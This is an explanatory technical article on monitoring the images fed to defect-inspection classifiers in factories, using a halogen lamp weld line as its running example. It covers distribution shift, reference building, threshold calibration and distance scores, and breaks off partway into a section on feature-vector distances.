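# Runtime input monitoring for image classifiers in industrial quality inspection

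## Inspection by image classifier, and how the images change

Runtime input monitoring checks the images sent to an image classifier while the classifier is in use. In industrial quality inspection, the classifier is a trained model that labels a photograph of each part, usually as good or defective, and the production line keeps or ejects the part accordingly. The monitor compares incoming images with the reference, a stored description of the images the classifier should be able to handle, and raises an alarm when they stop matching. It does not judge whether a part is defective.

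Factories need such a check because a classifier learns what a bad weld looks like from examples, not from a written definition. A person labels several thousand photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal parameters until its outputs agree with the labels. The resulting model works on images of the same kind, but there is no guarantee that it works on others. A factory eventually produces other images because lamps age, a supplier changes an alloy, or someone bumps the camera.

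### The lamp line

Osram's plant in Herbrechtingen, Germany, makes the H16, a halogen headlight lamp sold in large numbers to automotive suppliers. Inside the socket of each lamp, a laser welds an electrode to a contact fin, and the plant inspects every weld by camera. *Operating visual machine learning systems in a manufacturing environment* (Mascha, 2026) describes the setup. A rotary table turns the lamp into place, a diffuse light shines from below, and the camera photographs the weld through a pinhole in the socket. Osram retrofitted this equipment to a line not designed for it, so the pictures are full of reflections and uneven light.

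The first inspection program used hand-written rules to find edges in the image and match them against stored patterns. Reflections on the metal created false edges, and the electrodes were bent in more ways than the patterns covered. The program rejected many good lamps and missed defects. Its developer called it "basically a random number generator", and workers had to recheck every part by eye.

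Mascha, who worked in Osram's manufacturing IT, replaced the rules with a ResNet, a widely used type of deep neural network for images. According to *VMLC* (Mascha, 2023), a shorter account of the same line, the network had 50 layers and the labelled collection contained about 14,700 images, of which around 4% showed defects. The classifier labelled each image OK or Defect. The plant could not use finer categories at first because it did not yet know all the ways a weld could fail and had few images of some failures it did know.

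Such a system can make two kinds of mistake. An *escape* is a defective part that inspection passes as good, and a *false reject* is a good part that inspection rejects. A false reject wastes a lamp or a few minutes of somebody's time. An escape is much more serious because the part ends up in a car, and automotive customers expect to receive no faulty parts.

### From camera to verdict

Light from the weld passes through the pinhole and the lens to the sensor, which records a grid of brightness values. The camera's electronics correct these values and may compress the picture before sending it on. Software then prepares it for the network. *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?* (2018) lists the usual steps as decoding the file, cropping, resizing, normalising (shifting and scaling the pixel values into a standard range) and converting the values to the number format that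 the network requires.

A lamp image is greyscale and measures 188 by 120 pixels, or 22,560 numbers. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. A layer near the end reduces the image to a much shorter list of numbers, called the feature vector. The last layer uses the feature vector to compute a score for each class, and the network chooses the class with the higher score.

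### Why a good test result did not last

Developers divide their labelled images into sets. They fit the model's parameters on the *training set*, compare versions of the model on the *validation set* during development, and keep the *test set* aside until the end to estimate how often the finished model will err on new images. For experiments on the lamp images, Mascha used 40% for training, 50% for testing, and the remaining 10% both for checks at the end of training and as calibration images. Calibration images are images of the familiar kind that engineers use to set a monitor's thresholds.

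The estimate from a test set holds only if future images come from the same source as the test images. This condition soon failed for the first lamp model. The model was trained on 5,000 images taken over three days and reached close to 100% accuracy in validation, but that figure covered only the light, camera positions and defects from those three days.

The plant ran the model in parallel with the old program, and the model's performance soon fell. One common defect was a bead of metal on the weld. The first images had shown single beads, and when lamps with two beads appeared after a month, the model misclassified them. Something mechanical shifted the weld away from its usual place in the picture. The model also tended to classify overexposed and blurred images as OK, though no human could have rated them either. The light source varied from week to week, so Mascha had to collect and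 label images over a much longer period. The shifted images also reduced operators' trust, because pictures that looked alike to them received different scores. Their trust stayed low even after training on artificially altered copies of the images had fixed the problem.

More testing before launch would have helped, but only to a point. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) argue that held-out images rarely represent the variety a deployed network meets, and that collecting and labelling a new, deliberately different test set is often too expensive. Even a large test set would probably miss some unusual cases, such as two beads on one weld, which few people would think to photograph in advance.

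### Confidence as a warning

The cheapest warning signal would be the classifier's own confidence, the size of its winning score. Networks of this kind usually compute it with a function called softmax, which for two classes reads

$$p_{\text{defect}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{defect}}}}{e^{z_{\text{defect}}} + e^{z_{\text{good}}}}$$

where the two $z$ values are the raw scores from the last layer. The shares for "defect" and "good" add up to one for any image at all, including a photograph of the factory cat. There is no way to answer "neither". Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, a survey of monitoring methods, trace the problem to the closed-world assumption, under which every input belongs to one of the known categories.

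Confidence drops when the two raw scores are close together, which happens near the learned boundary between the classes, but an unfamiliar image may lie far from that boundary. Mascha illustrates this with a network trained on points from two interleaved spirals. When given points further along the spirals than its training data, the network misclassified many of them with high scores and gave uncertain outputs only along the boundary between the classes. He also argues that when defects are scarce in the training data, a network will tend to classify unfamiliar images as "no defect". The unrateable lamp images that were classified as OK, each a possible escape, fit that account.

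He also tested the idea on the lamp line. A second camera there photographs the lamp's other contact under different light and from a different angle, and he used 7,000 of its images as unfamiliar inputs. A threshold on the classifier's output, set so that 97% of the calibration images stayed within it, flagged a median of about 54% of the unfamiliar images. The standard deviation across five training runs was 37 percentage points, so a plant could not rely on the signal still working after the next retraining.

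Confidence is useful for finding borderline cases among familiar images. For *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing*, Bauer, Geng and colleagues (2025) photographed used gearbox parts and labelled them OK or not OK. They then re-examined the 635 images on which their models' confidence was below 0.75 and changed 106 of the labels.

### Changes in how the picture is taken

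Five things can change on an inspection line: how the image is produced, the product or its material, the types of defect, the share of defective parts, and the rule for what counts as a defect. At least three of these changed on the lamp line during its first project.

Image acquisition is the most familiar source of change, and includes defocus, a failing light and a shifted camera. How much these hurt performance depends on the method. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) measured their effect on the AUROC of five anomaly detectors, models that look for defects by learning what normal parts look like. An AUROC of 100 means perfect separation of good and defective images, and 50 means chance. Simulated noise, blur, colour changes and perspective distortion lowered the detectors' scores from 88–92 to 49–74. Real changes of background, lighting and camera angle, on a different dataset, lowered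 AUROC by 1.6 to 11.5 points. The simulated disturbances look much harsher than the real changes in the second dataset, so the large drops are a better guide to what can happen than to what happens in ordinary operation.

Faults in the signal path between camera and model are harder to spot, because the picture can look normal to a person. *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?* shows that a network's predictions change with the order of the colour channels (red-green-blue or blue-green-red), the cropping, and the order of two arithmetic steps. *SysNoise* (2023) shows that common software libraries decode the same JPEG file into slightly different pixel values, since some use a faster approximation of the decoding formula, and that accuracy drops when a model trained with one decoder runs with another. A software update can therefore lower accuracy even if nobody has touched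 the camera or the model.

The best measurements of such effects come from phones. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, mounted five phones in front of a screen in a darkened room, showed them all the same pictures of bottles and bags, and fed the resulting photographs to a single unchanging classifier. Accuracy was much the same for every phone, between 59% and 64%. Yet for 14–17% of the images, at least one phone's photograph got the right label while another's got a wrong one. They then varied one step at a time:

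- JPEG compression at three quality levels produced such contradictions for 7.6% of images.
- Saving the same picture in four different file formats did so for 9.7%.
- Switching between two programs that stood in for the image signal processor, the component that turns raw sensor data into a viewable picture, did so for 14%.

They found no evidence that the phones' processors or operating systems were a significant source. A factory camera photographing one product under fixed light produces less varied images than five phones, so the percentages will not carry over. In both settings, though, a stable average accuracy can hide many changes in individual verdicts, and replacing a camera or changing its compression setting is a real change of input.

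*Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (Muthu, 2026), by an engineer at the industrial computer maker Advantech, reports no new experiments but gives a practical list of causes for intermittent false rejects: exposure drift, mismatched colour conversion, dropped frames, mismatched metadata, and an unnoticed resize step. To find the cause, Muthu recommends saving raw frames, camera settings and time stamps, counting dropped frames, and doing a parity test, which puts the same raw image through the preprocessing used in training and the preprocessing used on the line and compares the results. Where a monitor copies the image also matters, because a copy taken before the faulty step will not show the fault.

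### New products, new defects, new rules

Images can change because the product changes, even when the camera stays the same. If a supplier had delivered contact fins with a shinier surface, the lamp images would have shown new reflections around sound welds. *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments* (2021) lists many sources of such changes, including worn tools, altered material properties, changes in earlier production steps, humidity, and the habits of different operators.

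A classifier can perform much worse on a product it was not trained on. Bauer and colleagues had 15,588 images of parts from two car transmissions and divided them into training and test images in several ways. With a random split, every fully trained model scored above 96% on the F1 measure, which combines missed defects and false rejects into one figure. When they held out whole categories of component, so that synchronizer rings or splines appeared only in the test images, the scores fell to between 63% and 71%. This is a severe test, because few factories would switch from one component to a wholly different one without retraining. It also shows that a random split can overstate how well a model will perform on new components.

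The two-bead weld is a new defect type. The problem extends beyond the single misjudged lamp, because on many lines nobody would discover the error. *A Continual Learning Framework for Adaptive Defect Classification and Inspection* (2022) describes a common arrangement in which only the parts that the vision system flags go on to a second inspection. Parts that pass are not inspected again, so they never receive a true label. If the classifier passes a part with a new defect, the plant's records will list that part as good.

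The share of defective parts can also change. Suppose the welding laser slips out of alignment and produces ten times as many bad welds, all of the usual kinds. Each image still resembles those the classifier was trained on. *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* (2021) does not count this as data drift, on the grounds that a changed mix of classes would not normally affect accuracy. Overall accuracy would indeed barely change, but many more defective parts would pass inspection. On undisturbed test images, Mascha's classifier passed 99.9% of good lamps and caught 94.4% of defective ones. At those rates, if one lamp in a thousand were defective, 56 defective lamps in a million would pass. If one in a hundred were defective, 560 would pass, while overall accuracy would fall only from 99.89% to 99.85%.

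Last, the rule for what counts as a defect can change. During the lamp project, opinion shifted on which welds were acceptable, so some images labelled Defect had to be relabelled OK, and vice versa. Every inspection task involves such decisions. Bauer and colleagues counted small, sporadic pitting, light scratches and cleaning stains as OK, and larger pitting as not OK. If a customer decided that no pitting was acceptable, some of the classifier's verdicts would become wrong even though the images had not changed.

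### What the changes are called

Statisticians describe all this with two quantities: $X$, the image, and $Y$, its correct label. The probability of meeting a given image with a given label splits into two factors,

$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X),$$

where $P(X)$ says how often each kind of image turns up and $P(Y \mid X)$ says which label is right for it. *Drift* is a change over time in the incoming images as a group, so it concerns $P(X)$. *Concept drift* is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, as when the rule for a defect moves. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) draws the same line, with "feature drift" as its name for a change in $P(X)$. Usage is loose, though. *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments* applies "concept drift" to any change in the two taken together, and a reader who misses this will come away thinking that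 an image monitor can detect concept drift in the narrow sense. It cannot, because it never has the correct labels.

Two further terms describe changes in the images themselves. In a *semantic shift*, the image shows something new that bears on its label. A *non-semantic shift*, also called covariate shift, changes the image's appearance but not its meaning. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent, so one image can show both, like a two-bead weld under a failing lamp. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) use "semantic shift" more broadly. They include changes to a label's definition and name an altered camera angle as a possible cause of semantic shift.

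The textbook definition of semantic shift is the arrival of a new class, which has to be loosened slightly for a classifier with only two labels. A weld with two beads may be a new kind of defect, but it still belongs to the model's existing Defect class, so the shift occurs within a class.

| Change | Does a single image look unfamiliar? | Do the images change as a group? | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
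| Image acquisition | Yes, if the change is large enough | Yes, if it persists | Non-semantic shift |
| Product or material | Often | Yes | Mostly non-semantic shift |
| New defect type | Yes, though perhaps only in a few pixels | Hardly, while it is rare | Semantic shift |
| Share of defective parts | No | Yes, in their mix | Label shift |
| Rule for a defect | No | No | Concept drift |

The row for the share of defective parts concerns label shift, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) leaves out of its tests because it does not change the range of images that can occur. Label shift still changes the mix of images in a batch. If $\pi$ is the share of defective parts, then $P(X) = (1-\pi)\,P(X \mid \text{good}) + \pi\,P(X \mid \text{defect})$, so a larger $\pi$ puts more pictures of bad welds into every batch. A check on batches may therefore raise an alarm even when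 the camera, product and classifier are all in order, though the plant would probably want to know about the rise in defects anyway.

Some unfamiliar images are harder to detect than others. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) used photographs of everyday objects as the familiar images and tested several detection methods on three kinds of unfamiliar image. Sketches of new objects were the easiest to detect, followed by sketches of the familiar objects, and photographs of new objects were the hardest. If that order holds in a factory, a monitor will detect a failing lamp more readily than a second bead of metal under good light, even though the second bead is the actual defect.

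### Where a monitor can sit

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues divide any check of a running system into two parts. Instrumentation turns the system's behaviour into something measurable, and the monitor compares the measurement with an acceptable range. The result can trigger an alarm or a fallback. For an image classifier, the measurement can come from three places, and Rahman and colleagues group the methods by which one they use.

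Input validation examines the same image that the classifier receives. One surveyed robot used a separate network to decide whether the camera image was similar enough to the training data, and switched to cautious driving when it was not. Activation inspection examines the numbers inside the classifier's layers. One method stores the patterns of active neurons that occurred in training and counts the positions where a new pattern differs from them. Output evaluation examines the classifier's final output, either its confidence or the consistency of successive answers.

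Input monitoring, which compares images with a reference from the training set, can fall into more than one of these categories. A monitor can have its own model of the training images and work without using the classifier. Many monitors instead measure how far the classifier's feature vector for each image lies from those of the training set, so they use the classifier's activations to test whether the input is familiar. The system that Mascha later built for the lamp line also uses these activations, since it reuses the classifier's layers in a network meant to redraw each image.

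Hodge and colleagues call a detector that uses the model's own features a filter, and a separate algorithm around the model a wrapper. A filter saves computing time, which matters on a fast line, but its quality depends on the classifier's. Mascha considers this a concern because training makes a classifier keep whatever helps tell the known classes apart and discard the rest, and the discarded information may matter in new kinds of images. If every weld in the training images had a single bead, the network could learn to detect a bead without recording how many there are. A monitor that reads the network's feature vectors would then classify the two-bead weld as normal.

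## Building the reference from the training set

To build a reference, an engineer chooses a set of images, turns each one into a list of numbers, and condenses those lists into a summary, such as their average. The engineer then measures how far other images of the same kind lie from the summary and stores these distance scores, one per image. A higher score means a less familiar image. The engineer needs the stored scores to interpret a new one. When Mascha tried different summaries on the lamp images, a score of 10 was well above the limit with one summary and far below it with another.

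### The steps

The reference images come from the classifier's training set, because the monitor should accept only what the classifier has learned to handle. The reference should therefore include known defects but exclude overexposed and blurred pictures that no human could label. It may also need altered copies of the training images. The lamp classifier coped with shifted welds once Mascha had trained it on artificially shifted images, so a monitor whose reference contained only the unshifted originals could raise alarms about shifts that no longer did any harm.

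Each image then goes through the same preprocessing as the classifier's input. If an engineer prepared the reference images with one software library and the production line used another, every image from the line would differ slightly from the reference for reasons unrelated to the part.

The next step is to choose a representation of the images. This is usually the classifier's feature vector, but it can also be the raw pixels or the output of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image into a short code and reconstruct the image from that code. Mascha compressed each lamp image from 22,560 pixels to 25 numbers. The summary is then fitted to these representations. For feature vectors, it is often the mean and the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of features varies together.

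The last step uses the calibration images, which should have played no part in the fitting. The software computes and stores their distance scores, and the thresholds follow from them. Mascha set the specification limit, the threshold for a single image, at

$$d_{\max} = F_D^{-1}(0.97),$$

where $F_D(d)$ is the share of calibration images that score $d$ or less. He had about 1,470 calibration images of lamps, so about 44 of them scored above the limit. Averages over groups of the same scores give the upper control limit for batches.

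### Why the thresholds need unseen images

Skipping the calibration images and taking the thresholds from the training images' scores is tempting because it leaves more images for the fit. Mascha's written algorithm for the lamp monitor does this, although he used held-out images in his experiments.

Thresholds set on the same images used to fit the reference summary are too tight, because the summary also fits the chance variation in those images. A mean, for example, lies closer to the vectors it was computed from than to new vectors from the same source. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) shows that, for normally distributed vectors, new vectors spread around a mean fitted to $n$ vectors with $(n+1)/n$ times the true covariance, while the fitted vectors spread with $(n-1)/n$ times the true covariance. With hundreds of images, the difference hardly matters.

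The covariance matrix causes more trouble because it contains many more numbers to estimate. Monitors often use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a deviation relative to the usual spread in its direction and needs the inverse of the covariance matrix. If normally distributed vectors have $d$ features, the average squared distance of new images exceeds that of the fitted images by a factor of

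$$\frac{n+1}{n-d-2}.$$

With 1,470 images, the factor is 1.02 for 25 features and 3.1 for 1,000 features. Once there are as many features as images, the matrix has no inverse, a problem that *MMDCP* (2025) describes for high-dimensional data generally.

Mascha fitted a mean and covariance matrix to the classifier's features for the lamp calibration images, then set the limit from the scores of those same images. The limit should have let through 97% of new images from the same camera, but the median over five training runs was 25%. He does not name a cause, but overfitting is a likely one, since a standard 50-layer ResNet ends in 2,048 features and he had only about 1,470 images for the fit. When he repeated the procedure on handwritten digits, with more than 8,000 images for the fit, 95% of new images passed. A Mahalanobis distance on the autoencoder's 25 numbers passed 97% of new lamp images.

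Neural networks can overfit in the same way, since an autoencoder usually redraws its training images better than others. Holding images out did not fully solve the problem. Mascha scored each image by how badly his plain autoencoder redrew it, and the resulting limit passed a median of only 76% of new lamp images, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between runs. He had also used the calibration images for checks at the end of training, so the model may have been slightly overfitted to them.

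The case for held-out images rests on a symmetry. Suppose the calibration images and a new image all come from the same source, and the summary was fitted without any of them. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, turn this ranking into a test. In terms of distance scores, the test computes

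$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration images scoring at least as high as the new one}}{n+1},$$

where $n$ is now the number of calibration images. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever $p$ is 0.03 or less will raise false alarms on at most 3% of familiar images. A training image breaks the symmetry because the fit has already pulled its score down.

The 3% false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets a plant might have drawn, but a plant has only one. Bates and colleagues warn that someone with an "unlucky" set can get too many false alarms for as long as they use it.

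Commercial software may not detect the mistake of using training images to set the threshold. Given only familiar images, a function from MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, by default targets a threshold that accepts 95% of them. If those are training images, fewer than 95% of new images are likely to pass.

An engineer with few images may not want to set any aside. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) compares a single split with methods that reuse the data. In tenfold cross-validation, for example, the engineer divides the images into ten parts, fits the summary to nine and scores the tenth. The engineer repeats this until every image has a score from a fit that excluded it. Ten fits take little computation for a mean and covariance matrix, but a lot for an autoencoder.

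### What to store

The table compares four kinds of summary for the lamp line. The estimated sizes assume 5,880 training images, 2,048 features per image and four bytes per number. The third column leaves out the classifier's computation, because the classifier has to run anyway.

| Stored summary | Memory | Extra arithmetic per image | What an operator can look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and spread of each pixel | 0.2 MB | Tens of thousands of operations | A map of unusual pixels |
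| Mean and covariance of the features | 17 MB | About 4 million | A number |
| Library of feature vectors | 48 MB, growing with every image | About 12 million | The most similar training images |
| Autoencoder weights | About 180 MB, or half that if it shares the classifier's layers | Billions | The redrawn image beside the original |

Pixel statistics take little computation but are crude. If the weld moves by one pixel, many of the stored values no longer match, even though the picture looks the same to a person. Principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of a few basic patterns, is more flexible. But Mascha's version first subtracts each image's average brightness, so it cannot detect a light that has dimmed uniformly.

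A covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of features and takes up 400 MB for 10,000 features. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022) reports that estimating a matrix of that size took at most a few minutes on a desktop processor, but that the time rose abruptly with more features. One solution is to shorten the feature vectors before the fit. *MMDCP* instead keeps only the spread of each feature and drops the correlations between them. This saves a lot of memory, but the monitor can miss images with unusual combinations of individually ordinary features.

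A library needs no fitting, and an engineer can extend it by adding vectors. But searching the library takes longer as it grows.

An autoencoder needs the most computation of the four methods, though the lamp line could run one alongside the classifier because the two shared most of their parameters. It also lets people see what went wrong. Mascha found that plant staff had trouble interpreting the scores alone, and there was strong demand for showing the redrawn images on the inspection screen. In one case, the network had never seen a diagonally bent electrode, and it redrew the lamp with something close to a good weld. An operator can understand the alarm by comparing the two pictures, without using statistics.

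### Known defects that look unfamiliar

Good parts are far more common than defective ones. In *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing*, a design proposal without measured results, Erkinov (2026) calls defect-free carpet "effectively unlimited" and expects some defect types to appear only a handful of times a month. The lamp line's training set contained about 235 defective welds (4%), divided among weld beads, bent electrodes, missing connections and other faults.

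A summary fitted to such a set mostly describes good parts, so a known defect can get a high distance score even if the classifier would label it correctly. The usual way of setting the threshold can hide this. Of the roughly 1,470 calibration images of lamps, about 59 showed defects, and 44 images scored above the threshold. Those 44 could all have been defects, in which case the monitor would have met its 97% target while flagging three-quarters of the known defects and no good lamps. An engineer should therefore check the pass rate for each class separately. These false alarms would not let bad lamps through, but they would make alarms for new defects harder to notice.

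One remedy is to fit a separate summary to the defects, if there are enough images of them. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) tested the Mahalanobis distance on sentences rather than images. Detection was poor when the model had trained on five examples per class and the covariance was estimated from only 60 examples, and best when both used the full dataset.

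A compromise is to fit a mean for each class but share one covariance matrix across classes, as *Learning After Model Deployment* (2025) does. The monitor then measures the distance to the nearest class mean. Fifty images of a defect may be enough for a usable mean, though not for a covariance matrix with millions of entries. On the lamp line, however, 96% of the images used to estimate the shared matrix would show good welds. Defective welds vary more than good ones, so the matrix would understate their spread, and the monitor would still treat many of them as unfamiliar.

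A library of feature vectors avoids estimating a spread, and a few stored examples of a rare defect can make close copies of it look familiar. But Mascha found one method unreliable, apparently because of the class imbalance. It compares the distance to the tenth-nearest image of the same class with the distance to the tenth-nearest image of the other class. If the library has fewer than ten examples of a defect, the tenth neighbour has to show something else.

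Leaving defects out of the reference is simpler, but the monitor would then probably flag many parts that the classifier already rejects. It would not make a good defect detector either. When Mascha trained an autoencoder only on good welds, the scores of good and defective lamps overlapped too much for use in production.

### One reference or several

Many plants have several cameras or product variants and must decide whether to pool their images. If a classifier was trained on images from only one camera, the other camera's images do not belong in its reference. If it was trained on both, the images can be pooled, but summarising them with a single mean and covariance is risky. *MMDCP* points out that the ordinary Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of the whole mixture rather than the centre of its own group. If two cameras produce equally large, well-separated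 clusters of feature vectors, the pooled mean lies halfway between them. An image that neither camera should ever produce could then score zero, which would mark it as the most familiar image possible.

Fitting a separate summary for each camera avoids this, and the camera that took each picture is always known. Product variants can be handled the same way if the production order records them. With separate summaries for good and defective parts, the monitor can't look up the right one because the true class is unknown during inspection. It has to use the summary for either the nearest class or the class the classifier predicts.

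Separate references also help detect mix-ups. If someone swapped the cables of the lamp line's two cameras, a pooled reference would accept every image, while separate ones should raise an alarm at once. Each camera also needs its own threshold. With a shared threshold, the camera with the more variable images would cause most of the false alarms, and the threshold would be much looser than necessary for the steadier one. However, each separate reference is built from fewer images, which brings back the problem of small samples.

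### Wrong labels and faulty images

Wrong labels don't affect a pooled summary, which ignores labels. They can distort summaries fitted to each class, especially for the smaller class. Twenty good lamps labelled as defective would make up about 8% of the lamp line's defect images and pull their mean towards that of the good ones. Twenty defective lamps labelled as good would barely change the mean of more than 5,600 good lamps.

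Faulty images cause problems whatever their labels. If blurred pictures get into the training set, the summary widens to include them, and the monitor may later accept blur as normal. If they get into the calibration set, they usually raise the threshold. Suppose 15 of the 1,470 calibration images are badly blurred and all score above the threshold. Only 29 of the 44 images above it are then sound, so the false-alarm rate is 2% instead of the intended 3%. The higher threshold reduces false alarms but also lets more unfamiliar images through.

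Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, found this pattern on nine datasets. Deleting the highest-scoring calibration images lowers the limit too far and increases false alarms, because some of those images are unusual but sound. They suggest that a person look at the highest-scoring images, perhaps 50, and remove only the faulty ones. In a factory this might take an hour.

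The check works only if faulty images get high scores. If the training set contains the same kind of blur, the summary already reflects it, and the blurred calibration images will score much like ordinary ones. So the training images need checking first.

### A reference from one week

Mascha notes that projects usually gather their data over a few weeks, while the finished system is expected to run for years. A reference built in one week of July reflects July light, one or two deliveries of material and the lamp's age at the time. By November many images may lie outside it.

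The resulting alarms would be annoying, but not necessarily false. The first lamp classifier, trained on three days of images, did get worse, so alarms from a monitor with an equally narrow reference would have been correct. Widening only the reference would stop the alarms without improving the classifier. New images should enter the reference only after someone has labelled them and either retrained the classifier on them or confirmed that it classifies them correctly.

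How calibration images are chosen can make a narrow reference look better than it is. Pictures taken seconds apart share the same light and often the same batch of material. If an engineer picks calibration images at random from the week, nearly every one closely resembles a training image, and the limit reflects only the variation from one part to the next. Holding out whole days is a harder test. If the engineer fits the summary to Monday through Thursday and calibrates on Friday, the scores include some variation between days. Even then, no split of a week in July can show how much the images will vary in winter.

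### HALCON's out-of-distribution detection

HALCON, a machine vision library from MVTec, has included a monitor for single images since version 24.11, released in November 2024. MVTec's *Machine vision software becomes even more powerful and user-friendly* (2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on bottles with red or yellow labels. If a bottle has a green label, HALCON reports it as "Out of Distribution" and gives a score for how far it deviates from the trained classes.

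MVTec's *Classification* follows the order described above: split the images, preprocess them, train and evaluate the classifier, then fit the detection. MVTec recommends saving the preprocessing settings to a file structure so that the inspection program can reuse them on the line.

According to MVTec's manual page for *fit_dl_out_of_distribution* (version 25.11), the user must supply the dataset used to train the classifier, with the same split and preprocessing. Reshuffling the split would put training images among the held-out ones. The function computes a threshold and stores it in the model. Users can change the threshold by hand, but MVTec advises them to evaluate the model again if they do.

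The function returns an error if the dataset has 15 or fewer training images per class and no validation images. Meeting this minimum doesn't ensure a good reference. For example, sixteen images of defective welds could hardly cover the half-dozen ways the lamp welds failed.

Once the detection is in place, HALCON blocks certain changes to the classifier, including further training and changing the number of classes. To make these changes, the user has to remove the detection with the "clear_ood" setting and fit it again afterwards. The restriction makes sense because further training changes the feature vectors, so the old reference would describe features that the network no longer produces.

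HALCON has a second method for classifiers that need frequent additions. According to MVTec's *Continual Learning*, a user can extend a model with new classes or new examples, and the software updates the out-of-distribution detection in the same step. The user must supply only the new images. A plant should still keep the old images, since it needs them to check that familiar parts pass after the update.

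It also helps to check that the monitor has reached the production line. MVTec's *Release Notes* for its Deep Learning Tool, a separate program for training models, list a fix in version 25.12 for a fault in which the program exported models without the fitted detection, even when the user had selected it.

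## Scoring a single image against the reference

The monitor computes each new image's distance from the reference and compares this score with the specification limit. The score can be based on simple image properties such as brightness, on the position of the image's feature vector, or on an autoencoder's error in reconstructing the image. The choice matters because a score that reacts strongly to a dimmed light may hardly react to a scratch.

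### Image-quality measures

Suppose an image has $N$ pixels with brightness values $x_1, \dots, x_N$. Its brightness is their mean, and its contrast is their standard deviation:

$$m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i - m)^2}.$$

Sharpness depends on the differences between neighbouring pixels. The Laplacian subtracts four times a pixel's value from the sum of the pixels above, below, left and right of it. The result is zero on a plain surface and large at an edge, so its variance over the whole image is a common measure of sharpness. Blur lowers this variance, but so does low contrast. If the light fades to half its strength, every pixel value halves and the measured sharpness falls to a quarter, even if the focus is perfect.

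A histogram gives the share of pixels in each of several brightness bands. If $h_b$ is the image's share in band $b$ and $r_b$ the average share in the training images, then

$$d_{\text{hist}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_b |h_b - r_b|$$

runs from 0 for identical histograms to 1 for histograms with no overlap. It can reveal a picture with both glare and deep shadow, which might cancel out in the mean. But it ignores position completely, so shuffling all the pixels would leave the score unchanged.

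An engineer can turn a measure such as brightness into a distance score by counting how many standard deviations the new image lies from the training mean. If lamp images had a mean brightness of 110 with a standard deviation of 4, an image with a brightness of 98 would score 3. *HALLELUAI* (2026), which describes a video generator, uses relative change instead, and rejects a clip if its sharpness falls more than a set percentage below the first frame's. A percentage is easier to explain, but it doesn't account for how much the measure normally varies.

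Combining several measures takes more care because they tend to change together. Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, computed 12 measures for each picture in a collection of 100,000 American driving images. They then trained a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network that transforms a complicated cloud of points into a simple bell-shaped one. If $\Phi$ is the list of $k$ measures and $\eta$ the flow, the negative log-likelihood can serve as a distance score:

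$$d(x) = \frac{1}{2}\|\eta(\Phi)\|^2 - \log\left|\det \nabla\eta(\Phi)\right| + \frac{k}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The first term measures how far the transformed point lies from the centre, and the second corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around that point. The score rises when a combination of measures was rare in training, even if each value is ordinary by itself.

They tested the flow on five images with six simulated faults: darkness, noise, dirt, blur, lens flare and a faulty shutter. It responded to all six, though at different rates. When they replaced the 12 measures with feature vectors from a small ResNet, they could not reliably detect any of the faults. Five images are very few, and street scenes vary more than welds. Still, a plausible cause of the failure is that such networks learn to recognise content regardless of picture quality.

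Another approach is to learn from examples of bad images. An autonomous tractor's camera may miss a person in the field when it has dirt, raindrops or fog on its lens. *Image quality safety model for the safety of the intended functionality* (Lee, Schätzle et al., 2024) describes a model that estimates how safely the camera can perform a particular detection task. If the estimate drops below a minimum, the machine can alert the operator or take other action. The first version reached a validation accuracy of about 90%. *Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality* (Lee, Schätzle et al., 2025) tests a later version on 1,592 images that were clear, dirty, foggy, covered in raindrops or overexposed. The model sorted them into safe and unsafe with accuracies of 97.6% to 98.9%.

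An oil film or coolant spray on a factory lens is a similar problem. But the tractor result applies to predefined faults. In MIRMI's *ICRA 2025*, a news item from a robotics institute in Munich, the developers say that getting realistic low-quality images is one of their main difficulties. A plant would have to produce such images for its own camera, whereas the flow needs only the training set.

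Quality measures need little computation, and when one raises an alarm, the operator knows at once whether to check the lamp or the lens. They respond best to faults that affect the whole picture. But they don't show whether a fault will affect the classifier. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) points out that changes which look alike to a person can affect a detection model differently. A weld classifier may cope with a 20% loss of light but fail on slight blur, and an engineer couldn't tell this from two equal quality scores.

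### Distance between feature vectors

A feature vector describes more of what the picture shows. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far it lies from the training images:

$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(f - \mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f - \mu)},$$

where $f$ is the new image's feature vector, $\mu$ the mean of the training vectors and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix. The inverse $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each difference by the usual spread in its direction.

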